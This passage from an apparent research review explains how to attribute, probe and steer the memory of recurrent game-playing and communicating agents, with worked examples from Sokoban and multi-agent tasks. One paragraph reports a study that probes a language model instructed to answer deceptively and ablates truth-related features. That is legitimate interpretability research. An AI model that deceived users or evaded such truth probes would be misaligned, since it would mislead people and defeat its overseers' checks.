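| Board shows the other bit (−1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |
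| Peer sends the other bit (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 2 |

All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. The second accounts for the difference between the score and what it would have been with the other board bit, and the third does the same for the message. The blank baseline can't distinguish synergy from redundancy, because it would also give each input half the credit in a duplicate receiver with the score (b + m)/2.

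Long sequences make the baseline harder to choose. *TIMING* (2025) points out that a straight line from zero shrinks every time step at once, so the network is given sequences unlike any it has seen. The paper's method instead keeps some segments at their actual values. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, needed extended experiments and advice from the method's inventors before integrated gradients gave reasonable results on an LSTM that classified reviews. They settled on a baseline consisting only of full stops, but numerical problems still made about 6 per cent of the Yelp results unusable.

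### Dividing credit at the gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each unit. Where a unit adds up its inputs, each input gets credit in proportion to its contribution:

```
credit to input j = (a_j * w_j) / (sum of all a * w) * credit of the unit
```

Here a_j is the input's value and w_j its weight. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by numbers near zero.

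An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit for a product between its factors. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues compare several rules in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019). The "signal-take-all" rule gives all the credit to the signal and none to the gate, which amounts to holding the gate fixed and using a signal of zero as the baseline. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) defends this rule by arguing that the gate still affects the size of the product, and so how much credit the product receives.

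This defence does not account for the board's role in the two-cell solution to the combining version, where b determines which cell opens and m supplies the number stored. Signal-take-all credits the message for that number but gives the board no credit for opening the gate, although flipping b would change the chosen door.

Arras and colleagues found the same problem in a simple game where coins count only after the agent has picked up a moneybag. They trained an LSTM without forget or output gates to predict the final reward. The moneybag opened the input gate for later coins, but signal-take-all gave it no credit. Rules that passed some credit through the gate did detect the moneybag's role. But on a standard LSTM that classified film reviews, those rules identified important words hardly better than chance, while signal-take-all was among the best methods. So a rule that works on one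 network may fail on another that uses its gates differently.

They also trained small LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence, so the correct attribution was known. For addition, four methods were almost perfect: signal-take-all, contextual decomposition, gradient times input, and occlusion, which sets one input to zero and measures the change in the output. For subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, only signal-take-all and gradient times input still worked. Occlusion gave the two relevant numbers only about 25 per cent of the total credit. Signal-take-all also got worse when the LSTM had more cells, possibly because the gates had begun to store the numbers.

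Contextual decomposition, from Murdoch and colleagues, treats interactions separately. It takes a chosen group of inputs and splits the hidden state in two:

```
h_t = beta_t + gamma_t
```

Beta contains what comes from the chosen group alone, and gamma contains everything that involves other inputs. To split a gate's sigmoid, the method averages each contribution's effect over the possible orders of adding them, much as the Shapley value does. In the earlier example, the board and the message each contributed 2 to a gate. Whichever is added first raises the gate by 0.38, and the other raises it by another 0.10, so each gets the average, 0.24.

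When the network multiplies a gate by a candidate, some of the resulting terms combine a contribution from the chosen group with one from outside it. These terms go into gamma. In the two-cell network, the product of a gate opened by the board bit b and a candidate supplied by the message bit m goes into gamma if the chosen group is b alone or m alone, and into beta if it contains both. Comparing the three results therefore reveals the interaction.

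In Murdoch and colleagues' tests on reviews, contextual decomposition recognised "my favorite" as positive inside the negative phrase "used to be my favorite", but the other methods did not. However, contextual decomposition holds the output gate fixed, and it failed the subtraction test. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) adds that the method only approximately separates the chosen group from its interactions.

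### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for LSTM agents by blurring one small region of the screen at a time. The saliency of a region is half the squared change in the agent's action scores:

```
S = 1/2 * || scores(original screen) - scores(blurred screen) ||^2
```

To check the method, they added pixels to some agents' screens to show which action an expert would take. Other agents saw random pixels in the same place. The two groups could not be told apart by how they played, but the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints.

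Only the current screen is blurred, so the agent's memory of earlier screens stays the same. In Pong, the map showed the agent attending to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that it was exploiting the game's predictability. That may be right, but the agent could also have been using the ball's position remembered from earlier screens. They made a first attempt to measure the role of memory by shrinking the cell state by 1 per cent. The next section discusses this kind of test.

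Atrey and colleagues tested whether such maps support the explanations that people draw from them. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about game-playing agents based on saliency maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They then changed the state of the game itself, so that every screen remained a possible one:

- In Breakout, a bright spot over a gap in the bricks had suggested that agents aim at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the gap's saliency rose or fell depending on its position.
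- In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Changing the score reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, but the maps stayed much the same. The correlations between the two changes were only 0.041 to 0.274.
- Also in Amidar, the saliency of enemies had suggested that the agent watches for those nearby. Moving enemies closer had almost no effect on their saliency.

These results cast more doubt on the explanations drawn from the maps than on the maps themselves. The Amidar agent did depend on the score, as the map suggested, but the map could not show how. The agents had no recurrent memory, so the tests do not measure how much worse the problem is for an LSTM. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

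Later work has addressed some of the weaknesses. The formula above counts changes to every action's score, so a region can look important because it affects actions the agent would never take. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes SARFA, a method that counts only effects specific to the chosen action. The maps also depend on the size and strength of the perturbations. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) added a procedure for tuning both, along with numerical tests of accuracy.

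Researchers still lack a complex agent whose true reasons for its decisions are known. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) rebuilds the Atari console in a form that provides gradients and reproduces 64 games exactly. Researchers can now check an attribution of the picture to the console's program against the known mechanism, but they cannot yet check an attribution of a trained agent's decisions in this way.

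### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it changes | What it holds fixed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One input, very slightly | All other inputs | None |
| Integrated gradients | All inputs together, along a line | The proportions in which they change | Chosen by the researcher, often zero |
| LRP, signal-take-all | Nothing; passes the score backwards | The gates | A signal of zero |
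| Contextual decomposition | Nothing; splits the state in two | The output gate | No contribution from the inputs |
| Perturbation saliency | One region of the current screen | Earlier screens, and so the incoming memory | A blurred region |
| TimeSHAP | Events or features anywhere in the sequence | The other recorded inputs | Training averages |

The methods often disagree because they make such different assumptions. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

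Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, compared attribution methods on an LSTM that predicts how many more cycles a jet engine will run. For each method, they set the top-ranked 20% of sensor readings to zero and measured how much the prediction changed. The change was about 35 cycles for both integrated gradients and occlusion, but only 13 for attention weights, which came from a separate transformer model. On data with six operating conditions, occlusion produced larger changes (61 and 52 cycles) than integrated gradients (42 and 35). However, the test favours occlusion, because occlusion also sets readings to zero. The test is also open to the same objection about unfamiliar inputs.

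Integrated gradients also did consistently well in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* (2026), which tested mostly transformers that recommend products or videos. Tracing attention weights gave inconsistent results, and for one model its ranking was nearly the reverse of the correct one.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions with the effects of changing 116 features inside a language model. Shapley-based scores had a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, but no significant correlation with their direction. If the same holds for communicating agents, an attribution might identify an influential message without showing which action it made more likely.

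Nguyen and colleagues also checked how stable the attributions were. Adding a little noise to the sensor readings hardly changed them, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Training a second LSTM from a different random start changed them much more, with correlations of 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. This could mean that the methods are unreliable or that the two networks rely on different readings. In the duplicate version of the doors task, for example, one training run could produce a receiver that uses the board and another could produce one that uses the message. Correct attributions for the two would then be completely different.

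## Testing whether a stored fact is used

Greydanus and colleagues shrank an LSTM agent's memory (its cell state) by 1 per cent without changing its screen input. This method can show that an agent's choices depend on its memory, but not which stored fact matters, because it scales all of them together. Testing whether an agent uses a particular fact requires changing only that fact.

Suppose that at the end of the wait in the combining version of the doors task, the receiver has the board bit b, the message m and the answer in three separate cells, and its policy reads only the answer. A probe recovers b perfectly. If we flip the cell for b just before the choice, the receiver still picks the same door. If we flip it just before the message arrives, the receiver picks the other door, because the network then combines the flipped bit with the message. The network therefore used b to compute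 the answer and only stored it afterwards. We can't learn this from recorded episodes, because the three cells are consistent with each other in every one.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that reading a fact from a network and steering the network with it make a stronger test together than either does alone. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, sets a demanding standard for steering. If an edit makes the probe read a different value, the result should match what happens when the value really is different. By this standard, an edited receiver has to choose the door it would have chosen with the other board bit, and hesitating or choosing at random would not count.

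### Ablation, patching and steering

If s is the network's state and s' is the edited state, the main kinds of intervention are:

```
ablation:  s' = s, with chosen entries set to zero or to their average
patching:  s' = s, with chosen entries copied from another episode
steering:  s' = s + alpha * w
```

Ablation tests whether the agent needs the entries. Setting an entry to zero is not always neutral, as with attribution baselines. In the two-cell solution to the combining version, exactly one cell is non-zero during the wait, so setting that cell to zero produces a state that never occurs in normal play. Removing many entries can also damage an agent regardless of what those entries contain. Researchers therefore need to remove an equal number of randomly chosen entries for comparison, and check that the agent can still do other things.

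Patching uses values that the network produced. To test whether the network uses b, we run one episode with b = 0 and another with b = 1, keep m the same in both, and copy the cell for b from one to the other. As a control, we copy it from an episode with the same b, which should change nothing. Li, Wu and colleagues patched the whole memory in their maze experiment by starting agents with a state from a settled cycle. A patch that changes one part of the state but not related parts can still create a combination that the network wouldn't normally produce.

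Steering pushes the state in a direction w, often the weight vector of a probe, with a strength alpha. If alpha is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the network may malfunction. Pushing the state along a random vector of the same length shows how much a push of that size changes the agent's behaviour regardless of direction.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used most of these controls on a language model they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They took a probe that detects truth and used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activations down into thousands of features. Then they removed equal-sized groups of features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped the answer between "true" and "false" in 13 to 27 per cent of cases. Removing features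 that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped it in 1 per cent. The model still answered "true" or "false" every time, so the edits had not simply broken it.

Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones, but changed fewer answers. A large shift in a probe's reading therefore doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. The gap in answers changed was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. In that test, removing the shared features changed 12.2 per cent of answers and removing the probe-only ones changed 8.5 per cent.

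### Sokoban and the DRC network

Researchers have applied these methods most thoroughly to a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, an agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in a walled eight-by-eight grid. The agent pushes a box by stepping into it but can't pull one, so a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The network is a DRC (deep repeated convolutional LSTM), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. DRC(3,3) has three convolutional LSTM layers and runs through them three times before each move, for nine layer updates in a row. Each layer's cell state holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Training is model-free, meaning that the network receives neither a model of how moves change the board nor a procedure for searching through possible moves.

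Unlike in the T-maze, the agent in Sokoban doesn't need to remember hidden facts, because it sees the whole board at every step. Its memory can still hold the results of computation, such as a plan that took several steps to work out.

### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe used only the 32 numbers at that square.

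Since the answer for most squares is "never", a probe could be highly accurate without finding any plan. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which scores each of the five possible answers separately, counting both false alarms and misses, and averages the scores. According to *Model-Free Planning*, Bush's summary of the work, the probes scored above 0.8 for the agent's moves and 0.86 for the boxes in every layer. Probes that read the raw observation scored about 0.2 and 0.25.

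That baseline is weak because the raw observation of one square contains no information about its surroundings, while the cell state at that square already includes information from its neighbours. A fairer comparison gives both probes a three-by-three block of squares. The gap is then smaller but still large. Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues list for each answer gives about 0.46 from the observation and 0.89 from the cell state for the agent's moves, and about 0.52 and 0.94 for the boxes.

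Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores its plan as a list of actions, one for each future step. Even when probes read the whole board, they predicted these actions only slightly better from the cell state than from the observation. The plan seems to be a map of directions, and the agent follows it by acting on the direction stored for its current position.

Next, they forced the agent to stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. The decoded plans matched the agent's later behaviour better as the passes went on. In levels where an obvious first push would block a corridor, the agent needed more of these thinking steps when the corridor was longer. When the corridor was two squares long, it solved at least half the levels without any thinking steps, but at 14 squares it needed three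 to do so. We would expect this if the plan grows backwards from the far end of the corridor and has to reach the entrance in time to prevent the mistake.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that their own DRC(3,3) sometimes creates such pauses by moving in a circle before it pushes a box. The plans decoded from the network changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times.

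### Steering the plan

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path (Agent-Shortcut), and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route (Box-Shortcut). Without intervention, the agent takes the short option. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had taken it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

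| Levels and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-Shortcut, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box-Shortcut, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in some conditions, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can deter the agent from taking it. Their success rates also varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points in the Agent-Shortcut levels. Box steering in the third layer is the clearest result, because random vectors almost never worked there. The first layer gives weaker evidence about boxes.

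In another 200 levels, the agent always blocked a corridor with its first push and failed, unless it had extra time to think. Steering it towards the right plan let it solve levels of this kind without the extra time. But steering only the box plan in the second layer worked no better than using random vectors, although probes for box directions score highest in that layer. Steering the agent's own path in the same layer worked well. A fact can therefore be easy to read in one layer but affect a particular decision elsewhere.

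Bush and colleagues also compared checkpoints taken every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. Checkpoints with more readable plans also solved more additional levels when given thinking steps. This fits the idea that the network uses the plans, but, like Lambrechts and colleagues' correlation between belief information and return, it is weaker evidence than an intervention.

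Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tested their network on much harder levels. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest edit that would raise the probe's score to a chosen value:

```
h' = h + max(0, alpha - h . p) * p / ||p||^2
```

Here p is the probe's weight vector, and h is whichever activations the probe reads. If the score is already high enough, the edit does nothing. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

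| Fact | Probe's F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box is next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target is next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The effect is the share of edits that changed the agent's action as intended. The best-case figure counts an edit as successful if at least one of the alternative directions worked, because the agent tended not to make pushes that would obviously get a box stuck. The probe for the next box scored slightly higher than the probe for the agent's direction but had less effect, so ranking these two facts by probe score would give the wrong order for their effect on the agent's actions.

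The figures for the agent's direction are lower than Bush and colleagues' success rates of over 90 per cent, partly because the experiments differed. Bush and colleagues edited several squares at every step, in levels with a clear alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, which left the rest of the stored plan intact, and when they stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan. Their later work adds another reason, which is that the agent's own planned path matters only when it isn't pushing a box.

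### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for each square, and a channel is one of those numbers viewed across the whole board. The three layers have 96 channels in the hidden state h, and 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, hold parts of paths. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

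Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the agent has made the earlier one. The later push then moves to a short-term channel.

The network builds and revises these paths with its kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolution applies at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the process as follows:

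1. Kernels that read the board switch on a few path squares next to boxes and targets.
2. Extension kernels copy a path one square further in its own direction, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker kernels let it turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the path.
4. The extension kernels also carry these negative values back along the path and erase it, which lets another route grow.
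5. Where short-term paths compete for the same square, each direction suppresses the others until the strongest one remains.

They tested parts of this account by intervening on the network. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. To test the erasing step, they took cases where a path had faded next to a negative value and made that value positive. This stopped the fading in 85 per cent of cases in long-term channels but only 49 per cent in short-term channels, where negative values also serve other purposes. They also multiplied the kernels that update the memory by 1.2. The original network could solve a zigzag level only up to 15 by 15 squares, while the modified network solved one of 25 by 25.

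To test the memory itself, they used an ablation that removes only what a channel carries over from the past. They set the channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the observation and the channels they had not ablated. The channel could still respond to the present board but could no longer store a plan.

| Channels ablated | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
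| The other 37 channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

In the last row, which compares equal numbers of channels, removing the memory of path channels did about four times as much damage as removing that of the other channels, so their greater number cannot be the only reason they matter more. The 10.5 per cent drop shows that the other channels also carry something useful from step to step.

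Three experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues together suggest that the network mostly renews its plan through its recurrent kernels, like the self-renewing cell described earlier. It seems to rely little on an open forget gate, although the LSTM equations might imply otherwise. Replacing the cell state c with its average at the start of each move lowered performance by only 21 per cent, and replacing the forget gate with its average lowered it by less than 3 per cent. When they replaced h with its average, the network solved no levels, but that result is hard to interpret on its own because everything the network does passes through h.

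Finally, they edited the channels to make the agent take a different action and compared the results with the best-case figures for the 2024 probes.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
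| Agent-movement probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are unsurprising because they belong to channels that come just before the output and hold only the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes mixed the path channels with others that only correlate with them. The results for the agent's movement support this well. But for boxes, the gap between the channels and the probe is within the margins of error, so the probe had already found a direction that the network uses.

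Four other networks, trained from different random starts, developed similar channels and kernels. In the original network, the mutual suppression between directions appeared within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps.

Twenty-one of the network's channels have no clear meaning. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and nobody knows how the network determines when to switch. Small changes to an obstacle or to the agent's starting position can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

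The researchers also differ on whether to call the process a search. Bush and colleagues saw the network drop bad plans for better ones and called this a search in both directions. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored estimate of each plan's value and found none, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare complete plans. In the 2026 account, the strength of a path's activation partly serves as such an estimate, which would let the network choose between routes without scoring a whole plan.

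### A partner's goal that can be read but not steered

Calvin Cao tried the same approach on a pair of agents in his blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)* (2026). The experiment is small, but it is closer to the question of social input than Sokoban is. Two agents start at the bottom of a nine-by-seven grid and have to reach goals at the ends of three corridors, losing reward if they collide. Each agent knows its own goal but has to infer its partner's from how the partner moves. Both agents use a modified DRC(3,3).

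Cao trained linear probes to read the partner's goal from one agent's cell state. The macro F1 score was 0.344 at the start of the episode, no better than guessing among three corridors, and 0.903 by step five. Cao then took the probe's vector for a corridor, scaled it to the size of the cell state and added it to the agent's memory during an episode. The agent's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but it carried on as before. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, by a factor of 1.35.

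The probe's score does not show that the agent remembered anything or inferred a goal that it could not see in its current observation. By step five, the partner may be in or near its corridor, where its position reveals its goal, and Cao does not report a probe trained on the current observation alone.

Cao also worries that the partner's goal could be decodable because the two agents share one set of weights. But sharing weights does not give one agent access to the other's memory, and the step-zero score shows that the goal could not be decoded before the partner had moved. The shared weights may have affected how the network encodes the goal, but the information probably came from watching the partner.

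### Why the injection may have failed

Cao's preferred explanation is that the probe found the **wrong direction**. A probe looks for whatever predicts the fact best, and the policy may read the same fact from a different combination of units. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this can happen with probes that predict a number by linear regression. If we describe the activations by directions that vary independently, the probe gives each direction the weight

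```
weight = covariance with the fact / (variance + penalty)
```

Without a penalty, a probe can give a large weight to a direction that hardly varies and has only a tiny covariance with the target. Suppose the network uses a direction with variance 10 and covariance 1, and ignores another with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. The probe gives the used direction a weight of 0.1 and the ignored one a weight of 10. A penalty of 0.1 hardly changes the first weight but reduces the second to about 0.01.

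Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer whose activations contain an ideal observer's beliefs, and on the language model Llama-2-7B, from which they read people's birth years. In both, the probe without a penalty fitted the data best, but steering with it had almost no effect. On the small transformer, it also predicted new examples better than the penalised probe, so an ordinary accuracy test would have favoured the probe that was worse for steering. Probes with a suitable penalty did steer the models, as did directions trained directly on the effects of interventions. These directions pointed roughly the same way as the penalised probes.

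These results make Cao's explanation plausible but do not confirm it. Cao used logistic probes, which Emneby and colleagues did not test, and Bush and colleagues steered a very similar network with logistic probes for individual squares.

**Redundant storage** could also hide a fact's effect. If three cells store b and the policy follows the majority, flipping any one of them doesn't change its decision, although the policy uses all three. The Sokoban network has several channels for each direction, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspected in 2024 that some of their edits failed because other squares still held the old plan. Cao's agent could also look at its partner again on the next step, so even if the injection had briefly worked, the partner's position would have contradicted the injected goal.

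It is also possible that the agent does not use its partner's goal. It might avoid collisions by checking whether the partner is near a corridor entrance, regardless of where the partner is heading. The goal would then be readable only because it correlates with the partner's position and movement.

Further interventions would give different results under each explanation:

| Explanation | Better direction, one copy changed | All copies changed, for several steps |
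|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Behaviour changes | Behaviour changes |
| Redundant storage | Little or no change | Behaviour changes |
| Fact not used | No change | No change |

If editing a stored fact doesn't change the agent's decisions, that result is informative only if the same method does change them when applied to a fact the agent certainly uses, such as its own goal. A positive result can also mislead. Emneby and colleagues cite earlier work in which artificial activations set off pathways that the network never normally uses, so researchers should keep their edits within the range of values from ordinary episodes.

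In a follow-up with the cooking game Overcooked, Cao injected the direction for "dish" into an agent with a 64-unit GRU, and the team's score fell by 20 points. The injection disrupted play, but we can't tell from the score whether the agent acted on a false belief about a dish or simply played worse.

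## Telling physical from social information

A probe could decode the partner's goal from the memory of Cao's agent, although the partner had never sent a message and the agent had only watched it move. Whether this information is physical or social depends on whether we classify it by channel, cause or content. The *channel* is the route by which a fact reaches the agent, the *cause* is the agent or object that produced the input, and the *content* is what the fact is about. The partner's goal is physical information by channel, because the agent learned it from its view of the grid, but social by cause and content, because the partner produced the input and the fact is about the partner.

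In the doors example, the board bit b is physical in all three senses. The peer's bit m is social in its channel and cause, but in the duplicate version its content is physical because it is information about the board.

### Hard cases

| Input | Channel | Nearest cause | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message that reports the board | Message | Peer | Board |
| A peer's piece standing on the board | Observation | Peer | Peer's position |
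| A peer's move that gives away a target only the peer can see | Observation | Peer | Target |
| A tool that a peer has left behind | Observation | Peer | Tool |
| The agent's own position, which records an old message | Observation | The agent itself | Whatever the message reported |

Causes form chains, so the table gives the nearest one. If a peer describes the board, the board affects the receiver only through the peer's choice of message. To separate the board's effect from the message's, we can change the message and keep the board fixed, or change the board and make the peer send the same message.

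*On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Asher and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of movement that works as a message. Three agents start at the left of three lanes and can't change lanes. A target appears at the right end of one lane, and only the middle agent can see which. The agents have no message channel, and every move carries a penalty. The middle agent can reveal the target with its first two steps: right then left for the top lane, right twice for the middle lane, and right then a pause for the bottom lane. A peer that sees the middle agent on its starting square needs a memory or a step counter to tell whether it has signalled the top lane or has not moved yet. A researcher who divided credit by input channel would find no social influence here. An agent can also signal by standing still, as one did in an experiment discussed in the next section.

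A peer's influence is harder to detect when it comes through a tool the peer has left behind. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, built Multi-Agent Craftax, a game like Minecraft in which agents gather materials and craft tools. Four agents learned from scratch, each for its own reward. When an agent used a crafting table, the table was one it had placed itself less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from a random choice among the four agents' tables. An agent's observation shows the table but not who placed it, so no analysis of the agent's inputs could show that a peer was involved. Ye and colleagues could measure the peers' influence because they changed the game to record who had placed each table.

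An agent can also use its environment as memory, which Zhou and colleagues call state-based bookkeeping. In their example, a speaker sees which of four squares, numbered 11 to 14, is the target. The speaker has only two symbols, A and B, so it must send two in a row. The mover starts at square 0 and can advance up to five squares per step. It has no memory and chooses each move from its current position and the latest symbol.

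| Target | Symbols | Position after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | A, A | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 12 | A, B | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 13 | B, A | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 14 | B, B | 5 | 10 | 14 |

The mover arrives in three steps, as fast as any agent with a memory could, because its position stores the symbols it has received. If an LSTM agent learned this trick, we could ablate its whole memory without affecting its play, and we might wrongly conclude that it didn't need to remember the messages. We could detect the trick by moving the agent to another square. After receiving B and A, the mover stands on square 9. If we put it on square 8 instead, it goes to 12 and misses its target. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding randomness to the agent's movement, which would destroy such precise records.

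### Which sense each method measures

| Method | Sense it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to inputs | Channel | Who or what produced the input |
| Replacing messages | Channel | Influence through what the agent sees |
| Probing the memory | Content | The route by which the fact arrived |
| Hiding a peer from view | Channel | Influence through objects the peer has moved or placed |
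| Removing a peer or changing what it does | Cause | The route, and often which fact mattered |

As the duplicate version of the doors task showed, a probe can identify the route only if the experiment leaves a single route open.

### A game with one route for each fact

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, designed a game with this property to study how agents come to communicate about themselves. Each of two agents receives a private state, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and independent of its partner's. At each of ten steps, an agent has to give two answers:

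```
answer about own state       = (own state + context + step) mod 3
answer about partner's state = (partner's state + context + step) mod 3
```

The context is another number, which the agent can always see. "Mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. The agent sees its own state only at step 0, and this part of its input is blank afterward. At every step it can send one of six symbols or stay silent, and the partner receives the symbol one step later. Each agent is a GRU with 128 units and its own weights.

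| State | Probe at step 0 | Probe at step 2 | Correct answers with messages | Correct answers with messages silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Partner's | 0.334 | 0.999 | 0.911 | 0.333 |

The scores are averages over ten training runs, and guessing gives 0.333. Linear probes decode the agent's own state perfectly at every step to the end of the episode. No message has arrived when the agent first answers about its partner, so that answer has to be a guess, and the best possible average for answers about the partner is 0.933.

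The masking shows that the agent keeps its own state in memory, unless it receives that information some other way. Its partner could report the state back, but the messages carry far more information about the sender's state than about the receiver's. These agents also received an echo of their own previous symbol, which could have given them information about their state. Wu and Xiao therefore trained ten more pairs without the echo, and the probes still decoded the agent's own state perfectly.

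The timing also provides a control for the partner's state. At step 0 an agent has no information about that state, so a probe that beat chance then would have revealed a flaw in the experiment. The agents can't see each other, so they can only learn each other's state through messages. The probe's rise from 0.334 to 0.999 therefore measures what two rounds of messages added to the memory. If the agents could watch each other move, the rise could also come from what they saw.

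The probes show only that the memory holds the partner's state. To test whether the agents use the messages, Wu and Xiao replaced them in three ways. When they replaced every message with silence, answers about the partner fell to chance but answers about the agent's own state did not change, so the ablation had not simply damaged the agent. Silence is a fair baseline because the agents often stay silent in normal play. The reverse test would blank the agent's own state at step 0 and check that only the answers about the partner stay accurate.

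The next test used symbols from agents in other training runs. At the first step with a message, the real partner's symbol raised the probability of the correct state from 0.334 to 0.803. Across 90 combinations of senders and receivers from different runs, the average gain was only 0.001. Over whole episodes, messages from other runs made the receiver less accurate than silence in 51 of the 90 combinations. The benefit correlated with how well the two codes happened to match (0.71), so chance variation doesn't explain the differences. The receivers were responding to the symbols but interpreting them by the wrong code, which shows that a peer can influence a decision without giving the receiver any correct information.

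The third replacement changed a single message. Wu and Xiao forced the sender to transmit a wrong symbol, then intercepted its next message. Some receivers got this message unchanged, and others got a symbol that the same sender had sent at the same step of a different episode. The substitutes have the same overall frequencies as real messages, so any difference between the two groups comes from the real message's information about the current episode. Wu and Xiao also subtracted the advantage that the real message has when no error has occurred.

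| Step of the forced error | Gain in the receiver's accuracy from the real next message |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.01 (not distinguishable from zero) |

By step 3 the receiver's memory already holds the partner's state, so one more message adds almost nothing. If we ablate a channel late in an episode, we may find little influence even though that channel supplied all of that information earlier.

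Task scores can mislead in a similar way. When Wu and Xiao tested context values that had never occurred in training, probes still read the partner's state perfectly from the network's memory by step 2. But only 32.9 per cent of answers about the partner were correct, no better than without messages. The messages had reached the memory but the network could not turn them into correct answers, so we would have been wrong to conclude from the score alone that the messages conveyed nothing.

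The echo is another hard case, because it looks like a message but comes from the agent itself. In one condition, Wu and Xiao delivered the agent's own symbol and its partner's in two unlabelled slots, in random order. Altering the agent's own symbol raised its probability of speaking at the next step by 0.235, while altering the partner's symbol raised it by only 0.070. The agents had therefore learned to tell the two sources apart, even though the channel no longer labelled them. They may have compared each symbol with the one they had meant to send, or recognised symbols typical of their partner's code. In this condition, researchers who attribute a decision to input slots also need the record of who sent each symbol to separate the agent's own influence from its peer's.

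### Learning from an expert in view

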